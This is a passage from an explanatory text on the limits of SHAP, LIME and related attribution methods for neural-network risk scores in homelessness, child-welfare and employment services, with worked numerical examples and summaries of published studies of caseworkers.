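The missing birth dates that puzzled the Colorado screener did lower the score, which we know because a linear model's weights give each contribution exactly. A puzzling attribution from a neural network is harder to interpret, and even an exact SHAP value is easy to misread. The attribution may accurately describe the network, or it may result from random sampling, the developer's choice of method, or the training run that produced this particular network.

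### Running the same method twice

KernelSHAP tries random sets of inputs and LIME makes random copies of a record, so a second run on the same client can return different attributions. The effect is easiest to calculate for the older method that averages over random orders. In our two-input network, S (many recent shelter nights) adds 0.20 in one order and 0.60 in the other, and its exact SHAP value against the all-zero client is 0.40. N (no housing subsidy) gets 0.30. If we draw *m* random orders, the typical error is

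standard error = *σ* / √*m*

where *σ* is the spread of the individual contributions, here 0.20. Ten orders give a typical error of 0.06, and about one run in six ranks N above S. With 100 orders the error is 0.02, and fewer than one run in 100 gets the ranking wrong. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, and keeping 95 percent of runs within 0.01 of the exact value would take about 1,540. Nobody needs to sample a network with two inputs, but KernelSHAP and LIME follow roughly the same square-root rule on larger ones.

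To choose a sample size, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, increased the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing much. They measured the change as the square root of the summed squared differences across inputs. For a loan dataset with 20 inputs, they settled on 3,000 samples for both LIME and KernelSHAP. For a dataset with seven inputs, KernelSHAP could run all 128 sets of inputs, which removes the sampling error. It is also worth repeating the calculation with different random seeds and reporting the spread for each input. Fixing the seed makes the software return the same answer every time but does not make that answer more accurate.

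Sampling more orders does not reduce the error that comes from using a small random sample as the background data. With four equally common kinds of client, the exact value for S is 0.25, but its value against a single reference client can be anything from 0 to 0.60. A random background of 100 cases typically shifts the result by about 0.03, and a background of ten cases shifts it by about 0.08. Every explanation that uses the same background has an error from this source, so the developer has to redraw the background as well as the orders to see the error.

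Sampling error is the easiest of these problems to fix, because more computing time reduces it. If the spreads of two inputs still overlap, the display can show them as tied.

### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of them, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They usually counted it as a disagreement when the methods ranked different inputs at the top, or gave the same top inputs in a different order or with different signs. All but one thought the scores from different methods could not be compared directly.

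The researchers then applied six methods to a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants. From seven inputs, such as age and number of earlier crimes, the network predicted whether COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, had rated a person high or low risk. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which had more inputs. They also disagreed at least as much about the networks as about logistic regressions trained on the same records.

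Krishna and colleagues suggest that a complex model is harder to describe, so different methods make different mistakes. That may be part of the reason, but methods can disagree about a logistic regression without any of them being wrong. Suppose the weight on earlier referrals is 0.4 and the average family has two. On the log-odds scale, three of the methods would give:

| Earlier referrals | Gradient | Gradient × input | SHAP value |
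|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +1.2 |

The gradient is the effect of one more referral. Gradient × input compares a family with one that has no referrals, and SHAP compares it with the average. For a family with no referrals, the gradient is positive and the SHAP value is negative, and both are correct.

This explains much of the pattern in the defendants' data. In a linear model, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of a case, equals the gradient, and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference equals gradient × input. Both pairs agreed strongly in the experiment, while the gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed strongly. High agreement on the top five inputs would have meant little, because any two lists of five out of seven inputs share at least three.

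In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the same network. When KernelSHAP disagreed with another method, they chose it 67 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for gradient × input. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third that one explanation matched their intuition better. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. (The paper's headline figure of 86 percent who used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do is 12 of these 14 people.)

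Choosing an explanation by intuition favors plausibility over faithfulness. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which managers at a company judged a model useful solely because its list of important inputs matched their business sense. Measuring faithfulness is better but may not identify a single best method. Sarpong and Commey note that a method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks last on another.

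Developers can also reduce disagreement between explanation methods by changing the network. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, a 2023 paper, presents a way to control the amount of disagreement during training. This might produce a network that is easier to explain, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) compared SHAP with nuSHAP, their own replacement for it, which scores an input by how often revealing it settles the model's output. They measured the overlap between the two methods' top-five lists on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the top places most weight. The average overlap ranged from below 0.1 to 0.84 across ten tabular datasets, and was close to zero for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between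 the methods' results, which is too strong for the datasets with the most overlap. The tabular models were regressions, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, so the comparison does not show how the methods would differ on a network like London's.

### Equally accurate networks

Suppose half of an agency's clients become chronically homeless, and a shelter and a hospital each assess every client as high or low risk. Each assessment is correct for 90 percent of clients, with as many false positives as false negatives, and the two are never wrong about the same person. One network learns to return 0.90 when the shelter's assessment is high risk and 0.10 when it is low. Another, trained from a different random starting point, does the same with the hospital's assessment. Both networks classify 90 percent of clients correctly, and no model could classify more of them correctly from these two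 inputs.

A client whom both assessments put at high risk scores 0.90 in either network. The average score is 0.50, so marginal SHAP attributes the 0.40 difference to the shelter's assessment in the first network and to the hospital's in the second. The other assessment gets zero each time. Both explanations are faithful to their networks, but a reader of either one could wrongly conclude that the assessment with zero contains no useful information. If the agency retrained its network every year, as London does, a client's explanation could change completely while their record and score stayed the same.

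Permutation importance has the same problem. Shuffling the shelter's assessment lowers the first network's accuracy by 40 percentage points but doesn't affect the second's. The range that Fisher and colleagues propose reporting would therefore run from 0 to 40 points for each assessment. A range that wide gives the agency reason not to read one network's ranking as a fact about homelessness.

The agency could also use the average of the two networks' scores. The SHAP values of an average are the average of the SHAP values, so each assessment would get 0.20. The average also predicts better here, with a mean squared error of 0.058 instead of 0.09, because it returns 0.50 when the assessments conflict. Averaging takes more computing time, and staff would be explaining two networks at once, but the explanation would depend less on the randomness of a single training run.

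The example exaggerates the effect by making each network use only one of the two assessments. Real networks often use both to some extent. How far the rankings move depends on how much the agency's records overlap.

### Repeated records and combined effects

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley's formula can give unhelpful answers even when the network stays the same and the calculation is exact. One of their examples is a redundant input. Suppose we add a copy of the shelter record, taken from another agency's database, to our two-input network with its four equally common kinds of client. Conditional SHAP originally gives a client with both S and N 0.25 for shelter nights and 0.20 for the missing subsidy. With the copy, each shelter record gets 0.117 and the missing subsidy gets 0.217. The missing subsidy now ranks first instead of second, although no client's score has changed. Treating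 the two shelter records as one input restores the original values.

Such choices can matter in an audit for discrimination. An explanation can fail to show that a model relies on a protected trait such as race, sometimes by design.

Their objection to how SHAP handles combined effects applies even to independent inputs. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, SHAP gives them equal credit. For a case with values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5. Yet adding one to the first input raises the output only to 1.1, while adding one to the second raises it to 11. Equal credit is a reasonable answer to how the two values together produced the output, but it doesn't show how changing either one would affect the output.

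Another 2023 paper, *Sum-of-Parts*, argues that the problem arises even in very simple functions. It proves that attributions to individual inputs cannot represent some functions that have only one group of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups can. This supports the advice to group closely related records.

### Would raising the input raise the score?

It is tempting to read a positive SHAP value as a sign that more of the input would raise the score. Kumar and colleagues give a short counterexample with one input, *x*, whose average is 0 and whose variance is 1:

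score = 2 − (*x* − 1)²

A person with *x* = 1 has the highest possible score, 2. The average score is 0, so *x* gets a SHAP value of +2, but any change to *x* would lower the score.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about this kind of inference for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the attribution that its own function would give it.

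Suppose we see only an input's attribution and have to decide whether the score rises or falls as that input increases slightly. Sensitivity is the probability that we answer "falls" when it falls, and specificity is the probability that we answer "rises" when it rises. Both are measured on whichever model gives us the most trouble. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and answers "falls" 30 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which already reaches the limit. This is what "no better than random guessing" means here, and it describes the worst case over a whole class of models, including models that nobody would train.

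The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The input can take any value in a range around the client's, and some background cases lie outside the neighbourhood we are asking about.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the client with a formula made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

We can see why the theorem holds by comparing two models that use only age. Both give a 40-year-old a score of 0.50, and both give 0.30 to everyone in the background, who are all under 30 or over 50. Near age 40, one model's score rises by 0.01 a year and the other's falls by 0.01 a year. By completeness, the SHAP value for age is +0.20 in both, so we cannot tell from it which model we have. The proof builds such pairs for any attribution and any two local behaviours.

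Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But SHAP meets both of the requirements here, and the theorem limits what we can infer from SHAP values. The theorem also applies only to inputs with more than a few possible values, which excludes yes/no fields.

Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether a worst-case result matters for networks that people train. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, moved one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test of whether increasing an input raised the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. LIME and gradients did much better on some tabular data, probably because they describe the model's behavior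 near the case being explained. None of the datasets came from social services.

These tests put SHAP at a disadvantage, because its values compare a client with the background and were not meant to describe small changes. But people do use them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results.

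The direct way to learn what a change would do is to make it and run the network again, as some Allegheny screeners did. For a yes/no input, one extra run is enough. For a continuous input, the number of runs depends on how sharply the score can change. Let *L* be the steepest slope the model can have, *δ* the size of the change we are considering, and *ε* the smallest effect we want to detect. With *n* randomly chosen values, the probability of detecting an effect is at least

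1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

If *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five runs detect an effect 92 percent of the time. Checking ten inputs jointly takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs.

### A zero for the input that settles the score

Yes/no inputs are not safe from misreading either. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two such inputs, which we can rescale into probabilities and apply to shelter clients:

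| | Few recent nights | Many recent nights |
|---|---|---|
| Has not just left hospital | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Has just left hospital | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Consider a client who has just left hospital and has many recent shelter nights, with the four kinds of client equally common in the background. The average score is 0.35. If we reveal the hospital record first, the expected score rises to 0.40, and revealing the shelter nights then adds nothing. In the opposite order, the shelter nights raise it to 0.45 and the hospital record lowers it to 0.40. The SHAP values are

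- hospital: (0.05 − 0.05)/2 = 0
- shelter nights: (0.10 + 0)/2 = 0.05

Yet the hospital record alone guarantees this client's score of 0.40. Changing the number of nights would not affect the score, while changing the hospital record would raise it to 0.50.

Létoffé and colleagues call an input relevant if it belongs to some smallest possible set of inputs that guarantees the output. By that definition, only the hospital record is relevant here, but SHAP assigns all the importance to shelter nights. nuSHAP would give the hospital record 1 and shelter nights 0, because the hospital record determines the score whichever input is considered first.

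*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists the forms such errors can take, including zeros for relevant inputs and higher values for irrelevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one in yes/no functions with any number of inputs. The 2026 paper adds an example in which the output changes too smoothly for sudden jumps to be the cause of the error.

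The arithmetic is right, but whether it exposes an error depends on what we want to know. Comparing the client with each background case separately shows where the zero comes from. Neither background case had a hospital stay, but the client's hospital record gets +0.10 against the one with few nights and −0.10 against the one with many. These values cancel, as those for the time of day nearly did in Merrick and Taly's bicycle example. A display that showed both values would make clear that the hospital record mattered.

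The logical definition also has a weakness, because it ignores the size of an effect unless the developer sets a threshold. Without one, it treats an input that could move the score from 0.40 to 0.41 as no less relevant than one that could move it to 0.90. Létoffé and colleagues call for researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Their examples prove that an input with a SHAP value of zero can still influence the output, but they do not show how often this happens in trained networks. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of such functions to future research.

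### When a local explanation is informative

Sarpong and Commey argue that many apparent failures come from choices the developer did not report. For SHAP, these include the value that replaces an unknown input and the cases the client is compared with. In their view, a result that depends on the reference case is a failure only if the researcher hides the choice or presents the result as the only correct one. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

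This is a good reply to much of the disagreement between methods. The gradient and the SHAP value in the referrals table do not conflict, because they measure different things. The reply is weaker against the impossibility theorem, because in the age example we could state every choice and still not know whether the score rises or falls at age 40.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an explanation adds to what we already knew. It compares the models in a given class that give the client the observed score with the subset that would also produce the same explanation. The paper calls the explanation informative if this subset is less flexible, as measured by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a set of models can fit random labels. If the subset could still fit almost any pattern, we learn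 little from the explanation about how the actual model treats other clients.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unrestricted depth, but is informative for sufficiently shallow ones. Gradients are not informative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative if the slope and curvature are small enough. The SHAP results concern trees, so they do not directly cover neural networks. Günther and colleagues conjecture that the same pattern holds much more widely.

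We can infer more from a SHAP value when we know the model is linear. If a score is linear in log-odds, and a family with three more referrals than average has a SHAP value of 1.2 for referrals, the weight must be 0.4 per referral. We can then work out the contribution for any other number of referrals. We couldn't do this from the same SHAP value if the model were an unrestricted network.

An agency that wants to keep its network could limit how sharply the score can change and tell staff the limit. It could also report how far an explanation applies beyond one record, for example that the attributions stay nearly the same if the client's shelter nights rise or fall by five.

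## Do the listed factors say what causes the risk or what would lower it?

An attribution can describe a network correctly and still mislead someone who wants to help the client. It shows how the network uses an input to reach a score, while a caseworker usually wants to know what is putting the client at risk and what would reduce that risk. A network can predict well without learning either. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that treated a higher attribution as a sign that an input matters more in the world, and they argue that such claims need a separate, explicit causal model. Dillon, LaRiviere, SHAP co-inventor Scott Lundberg and colleagues give a similar warning in SHAP's own documentation. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, they caution against assuming that SHAP can identify what decision makers should change to get different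 outcomes.

### A needs assessment in London

For example, one input to London's network counts how often staff assessed a client with the SPDAT, a questionnaire that many communities use to decide who gets help first. In their global explanation of the network, VanBerlo and colleagues report that an assessment in the previous 30-day period strongly raised the predicted risk. They suggest this may be to the credit of the caseworkers, who seem to have identified high-risk clients weeks in advance.

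That is one possible reading, but it cannot be confirmed from the explanation. Suppose caseworkers assess 200 of 1,000 shelter clients, and 40 percent of them become chronically homeless, compared with 10 percent of the other 800. A network whose only input was whether a client had been assessed would give assessed clients a score of 0.40. The average score would be 0.16, so for those clients the assessment would have a SHAP value of +0.24. This table shows three ways the same records could have come about.

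| Effect of the assessment | Risk of the 200 without it | Chronically homeless clients if assessments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None, because staff pick clients already at high risk | 40% | 160 |
| Raises the risk | 10% | 100 |
| Lowers the risk by leading to help | 50% | 180 |

The current total is 160, and the SHAP value is +0.24 in every row. In the last row, the assessments prevent 20 cases of chronic homelessness even though they have a large positive attribution.

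The second row seems unlikely, although some clients might stay in a shelter longer while they wait for housing that an assessment made available. The last row is plausible. According to the City of London's *Coordinated Access* page, staff assess a household's situation and connect it to financial and other support.

Even if the assessment has no effect, it may not reflect anyone's judgement. In nearby Hamilton, the city's *Homeless Triage and Assessment Policy* (2023) directs staff to complete a short version of the questionnaire within 14 days of intake, so an assessment there may show only that the client arrived recently. London has also assessed people in bulk, completing more than 350 assessments during one "Housing Stability Week", according to Global News. The input may also show which clients are still in contact with services, because VanBerlo and colleagues entered zero for any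 period in which a client had no service records.

A repeat assessment can also reflect a worker's decision to help. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier interviews in which workers sometimes reassessed a client to justify a service they already thought the client needed.

An assessment may predict chronic homelessness because caseworkers choose whom to assess. London could test this by looking at periods or shelters in which staff assessed everyone on a schedule. If an assessment predicted chronic homelessness equally well there, the caseworkers' choice could not be the explanation.

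### Housing subsidies

The same global explanation shows that clients with few days of housing subsidy get higher scores. A causal reading is easier to believe here, since a subsidy helps a client pay rent and so leave the shelter. VanBerlo and colleagues also cite research linking subsidised housing to less chronic homelessness, and evidence from elsewhere that subsidies help prevent it. But that support comes from outside the network, and the explanation could look the same if agencies gave subsidies mainly to clients who were about to find housing anyway. Part of the association also follows from the label, because nights in a subsidised flat don't count towards the 180 that define chronic homelessness.

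The way agencies choose clients can also hide a benefit. If they give subsidies to the people at greatest risk, those people may still do worse than average even with that help, and the network could associate subsidies with higher risk.

*Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes a related danger in employment services. A model trained on data from a period when some jobseekers received priority support will probably underestimate their risk once that support goes to others. In London, a client might get a low risk score because similar people used to receive subsidies, and then lose the chance of a subsidy because of that score.

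### When the label is an agency's decision

An explanation can also mislead because of what the network learned to predict. Allegheny's model predicts removal from home, so its explanations show what tends to precede removal, which includes being visible to the agency as well as harm to the child. Suppose that 10 percent of children are harmed, whether or not their families use public services. The agency finds and removes 80 percent of the harmed children in families that use services and 40 percent in families that don't, and never removes an unharmed child. The removal rates are then 8 and 4 percent. A network trained on removals would correctly learn that service use doubles the chance of removal, and a faithful explanation would list it as a risk factor, although children in both groups are equally likely to be harmed.

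*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* suggests how much of a risk assessment can consist of caseworkers' opinions. The 2022 paper examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, or WARM, a form that more than 30 American states have adopted. The paper used a regression, not a neural network, to predict the overall risk to a child from the ratings on the form. The rating for parents' cooperation with the agency had the largest odds ratio. Each additional point on that rating meant less cooperation and multiplied the odds of a higher overall risk by about 1.5.

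Caseworkers give both the cooperation rating and the overall risk rating. Parents who refuse to cooperate may be more likely to harm their children, or a caseworker who has had a difficult visit may rate everything about the family more harshly. The cooperation rating correlated at 0.5 or more with several ratings of the care a child received, which fits either explanation. Another objection in the paper is that the rating measures how parents respond to an intervention rather than whether the intervention works.

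Caseworkers' answers on the form often differed from their own case notes. Among cases whose notes described an unsafe home, 31.5 percent were marked "no risk" on that item of the form. For economic hardship, the figure was 27 percent. Some of these differences may be legitimate, because circumstances can change during an investigation. But a small attribution for the home environment could mean that the form often omitted the danger.

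*A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (2022) proposes predicting whether a foster child will move to another placement within six months and giving caseworkers a monthly list of the 100 children at highest risk. Some moves are harmful disruptions, but others might take a child to a better home, and an explanation of the prediction would combine the reasons for both.

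Changing the label a model is trained to predict can change who is selected, as well as what an explanation shows. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe research on American tax audits in which predicting the amount of misreported income, instead of the probability of misreporting, distributed audits much more equitably without an added fairness rule. Child welfare agencies have no equally direct measure of harm, so they may need to check a label against outside records, as Allegheny did with hospital data.

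### Proxies for race and income

A model that leaves out race or income can still use that information if other inputs, called proxies, carry it. In the WARM data, caretakers' stress was highly correlated with their employment and economic resources, so a model without income could still respond to poverty through the stress rating.

Suppose half of an agency's families belong to group A and half to group B, and 20 percent of the children in each group suffer harm. The network does not receive the group as an input. It returns 0.30 for families on public benefits and 0.10 for the others, because those are the removal rates in its training data.

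| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families on benefits | 80% | 20% |
| Average score | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Families flagged above 0.25 | 80% | 20% |
| Children who suffer harm | 20% | 20% |
| Marginal SHAP value for group | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are correct because the network never uses the group, but the network still flags four times as many families in A. Conditional SHAP can detect the connection between benefits and group, but it gives the group a value of only 0.03 for an A family on benefits, which could easily reassure an auditor.

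Comparing scores with removals would not reveal the problem either, because the average scores match the removal rates in both groups and the network would look accurate. The auditor needs a measure of harm that does not depend on the agency's decisions, and reliable records of each family's group. Group records can also be wrong. In Toronto, Moon and colleagues heard about a frustrated white shelter client who told a worker that he was Black. Workers there record the answer they are given, so one client can be listed under different races at different sites.

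A larger attribution for a protected trait does not necessarily mean worse treatment. If neighbours report families in group A more readily than families in group B for the same behaviour, three referrals for a group A family may indicate no more danger than two for a group B family. A network could use group membership to correct for this and make its errors more equal between the groups, although the law may forbid using race that way.

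London's LIME check for predictions that depend on a single demographic input can detect direct use of age or citizenship, but it can miss a combination of other records that carries the same information. A dishonest developer could also defeat it. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but shows no bias on the unrealistic records that LIME and KernelSHAP create, so the explanations from both methods hide the discrimination.

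### Causal versions of SHAP

Marginal and conditional SHAP take no account of which inputs influence which. Causal SHAP adds a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To find the network's output for a set of known inputs *K*, it computes

*v*(*K*) = average of *f*(*X*) after setting the inputs in *K* to the client's values

Setting an input changes whatever it influences but not its causes. We can see the difference in network A from the section on related inputs, where S (many recent shelter nights) and N (no housing subsidy) always occur together. A client with both S and N gets a score of 0.80, compared with an average of 0.45.

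| Version of SHAP | Shelter nights | No subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Conditional | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Causal, if lacking a subsidy leads to shelter nights | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Causal, if shelter nights lead to losing a subsidy | 0.325 | 0.025 |

In the third row, losing the subsidy is assumed to cause many shelter nights, so taking away the subsidy alone raises the average output to 0.80. Setting shelter nights first raises it only to 0.55, because half of the clients keep their subsidies. In the fourth row, shelter nights are assumed to cause the loss of the subsidy, and the result is almost reversed. We can't tell from these records which row is right, because every client has both or neither. If something else, such as losing a job, caused both, causal SHAP would give the marginal values.

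The effect can be smaller. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) considers a model that estimates M from X and Y, where X influences M and M influences Y. Accounting for the direction of these influences raises X's attribution from about 0.31 to 0.375 and lowers Y's from about 0.19 to 0.125.

A correct graph of the inputs may still be insufficient if the outcome itself influences some of them. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. On average, their blood glucose is

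85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 if the patient has diabetes

A blood sugar reading of 125 is typical of someone with diabetes who ate nothing, but also of someone without diabetes who ate 100 units of carbohydrate. A good model therefore predicts a lower probability of diabetes when a patient with that reading ate more carbohydrate. Carbohydrate intake gets a negative attribution, although eating carbohydrates doesn't prevent diabetes. Child welfare records could produce a similar pattern. If more home visits lead staff to record more concerns, then among families with the same number of concerns, those with more visits may appear safer.

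Martin and Haufe report that an existing causal version of SHAP, which explains the model's output, still gives carbohydrates a negative value. Their own method observes one input while setting the others:

contribution of input *i* = average outcome given *i*, with *K* set − average outcome with *K* set

Breakfast now gets zero, because setting the glucose reading does not change who has diabetes. But this calculation measures how the inputs relate to the outcome, so a particular network may still use breakfast. An agency would need another method to find out what its network computes.

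The causal knowledge is also hard to obtain. The method assumes that the graph is correct and that no unrecorded factor influences several of the variables. It can also require fitting two models for every combination of an input and a set of other inputs, or up to 10,240 fits for ten inputs. Martin and Haufe tested it on invented data and on protein measurements with a known causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses software to infer the graph from data, but Martin and Haufe caution that finding a valid graph often takes expert knowledge. In social services, a caseworker's impression of a family may go unrecorded and still influence both what goes into the record and what happens next. An agency could draw several plausible graphs with its staff and check whether the attributions agree.

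### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would alter the score. For a client with many shelter nights and no subsidy in our two-input network, the explanation might be that a subsidy would lower the score from 0.80 to 0.30. Some child welfare screeners have asked for this kind of what-if answer, but it still describes how the network behaves. In London, removing last month's assessment from a client's record might also lower the score, but it would not help the client.

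Martin and Haufe cite several studies that use a causal graph to make counterfactuals more realistic. If a subsidy also reduced the client's shelter nights over the following months, both inputs would change and the score would fall to 0.10. To calculate this, the developer has to know how much subsidies reduce shelter nights.

Estimating whether the subsidy would lower the client's actual risk requires a different model, one that estimates a person's outcome with and without a particular form of help. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call this counterfactual prediction. It requires records of who received the help and of the factors that influenced both that decision and the outcome. A randomised trial removes the need to record all those factors, but it may be unethical or too expensive. Some researchers instead use cases assigned at random to different decision-makers, who may differ in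 how readily they offer help.

Estimates of how much help would lower each client's risk can change who gets help first. Suppose a subsidy would reduce one client's risk from 0.80 to 0.75 and another's from 0.40 to 0.10. The first client has the higher score, but the second client's risk would fall six times as much. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that employment services may prioritize high-risk jobseekers because they expect early help to work, or because they believe those jobseekers deserve more support. A city that wants its help to have the most effect would choose the second client, but one that believes high-risk clients deserve more support could still choose the first.

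## Do explanations help caseworkers decide better?

Even if an attribution does not show what causes a client's risk, it could help a caseworker judge whether to follow the score. A direct test would compare staff decisions made with a score and an explanation to those made with the score alone. Most studies have measured something easier, such as how useful staff find an explanation, how much they trust the model, or how confident they feel. All of these can improve while decisions stay the same or get worse.

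One way for decisions to get worse is over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. Of every 1,000 children investigated in Allegheny County, the first model would have flagged 70 who went into care and 174 who did not. If we count the second group as wrong flags, and imagine that screeners follow 60 percent of all flags, an explanation could change their decisions in two ways:

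| | Correct flags followed | Wrong flags followed |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 42 of 70 | 104 of 174 |
| Explanation makes screeners follow 80% of all flags | 56 of 70 | 139 of 174 |
| Explanation leads them to follow 80% of correct flags and 50% of wrong ones | 56 of 70 | 87 of 174 |

In the second row, over-reliance has grown, and the county could have got the same result by telling screeners to follow more flags. The explanation helps screeners tell a right score from a wrong one only in the third row. Screeners might report more trust and confidence in both cases, so the county could not use a questionnaire to distinguish the two.

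### Guessing at the score in Allegheny County

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at Allegheny's hotline. The county had used its tool for about five years, but the tool gave staff only a number or a message, without reasons. Some screeners had made a game of betting on the score a family would get. They often predicted it accurately, but their theories about the model were only partly right.

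| What staff believed raises the score | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More earlier referrals | Raised the score |
| Younger children | Mostly raised the score |
| More people on the report | More parents, alleged perpetrators or victims raised it, but more children lowered it |
| More contact with public services | Substance abuse records raised it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and welfare records had played no part since 2018 |

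A screener who thinks a large number of children raised a score will discount it, even when the number of children actually lowered it. A list of each input's contribution to the score would correct that mistake, and the county could have produced an exact list because its model is linear. The county had published technical documentation for outsiders but deliberately told its own staff little, in case they altered entries to get the score they wanted.

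Several workers thought that knowing more would help them judge when to trust a score. One screener asked to see the top three influences, and another wanted to remove items and see the resulting score. These interviews are good evidence that staff wanted explanations, but the county had not shown them any, so nobody could observe the effect on decisions.

Staff also had reasons unrelated to trust for following a score. Some accepted high scores against their own judgement because they believed the county's analytics team was watching how often they overrode the scores. One supervisor said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool", and an explanation would not remove that pressure.

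### What screeners in Colorado found useful

Zytek and colleagues worked for a year with 19 screeners and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado, to design Sibyl, a set of displays for the 461-input linear model described earlier. They first asked three teams to decide seven to nine past cases each, with the model's score but no explanation. The teams tended to ignore the score when it disagreed with their intuition. The researchers then designed five displays and tested four of them with 13 screeners, who completed 73 case analyses and could name any display that had helped.

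| Display | What it showed | Called helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Case details | SHAP values for this child's score | 91.8% |
| Distributions | Input values among past cases with a given score, and how many of those children were removed | 20.5% |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if the inputs changed | 16.4% |
| Factor importance | Permutation importance for the whole model | Never |
| Similar cases | Histories of past children with similar records | Not tested |

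The screeners said earlier that the importance ranking seemed intuitive but was too much to take in during a decision. Their teams spend five to ten minutes on a case, with only one or two spent discussing what to do. The screeners thought the ranking might be useful in training.

The 91.8 percent measures how useful the screeners said the SHAP display was. That display was the first page they saw, which may have helped its rating. The case descriptions were real reports with the names changed, but the researchers used software to generate the input values to protect privacy. These invented records had no real outcomes, so the researchers could not check whether a screener had decided correctly. All the participants had access to the explanations, so we cannot compare them with screeners who saw only the score.

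Trust and confidence were also self-reported. Screeners' most common reason for trusting the model was that its score matched their own view, but trust based on agreement does little to help a screener who is wrong. They also said that particular risk and protective factors in the SHAP display increased their trust, while missing or confusing information reduced it.

The screeners said they had relied on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 15.6 percent of cases. A separate group of 12 data and social scientists said the same in 46.4 percent of cases, and one admitted deferring to the model completely after failing to understand a case. Tests on people who don't do the job could therefore give a poor estimate of how much experienced staff over-rely on the model.

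The screeners had asked for what-if answers, but when they saw the sandbox they worried that colleagues would read it as advice or as evidence of real causes. They preferred to keep it for reviewing past decisions.

The screeners had a different objection to seeing similar past cases. Their training discourages them from basing a decision about one family on another that looks similar. Such comparisons can introduce bias or create a self-fulfilling prophecy. If past screeners had been quick to investigate a certain kind of family, those investigations would become a reason to investigate the next such family. The researchers left this display out of the test, although county officials thought it might help them look into unusual scores later.

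### Confidence among employment counsellors

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?*, tested explanations during real work at a public employment agency in a European country. Counsellors there rate each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, they first saw a rating that XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, produced from 95 inputs. They could keep or change this rating, and then scored their confidence in their final rating from 1 to 5. At three of the six job centres, chosen at random, they also saw the six most influential inputs according to SHAP.

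The researchers wanted to know whether counsellors felt surer when an explanation agreed with what they already believed. They inferred those beliefs from the counsellors' final ratings, using a regression that picked out the seven inputs most closely associated with them, including age and receipt of a social integration subsidy. They then counted how many of these appeared among SHAP's top six for each person. If *C* is average confidence, the effect they estimated is

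(*C* with many matches − *C* with few matches), explanation shown − (*C* with many matches − *C* with few matches), explanation hidden

Comparing four or more matches with none, it was 0.28 points. Their regression implies these averages:

| | No matches | Four or more matches |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation hidden | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Explanation shown | 3.63 | 3.77 |

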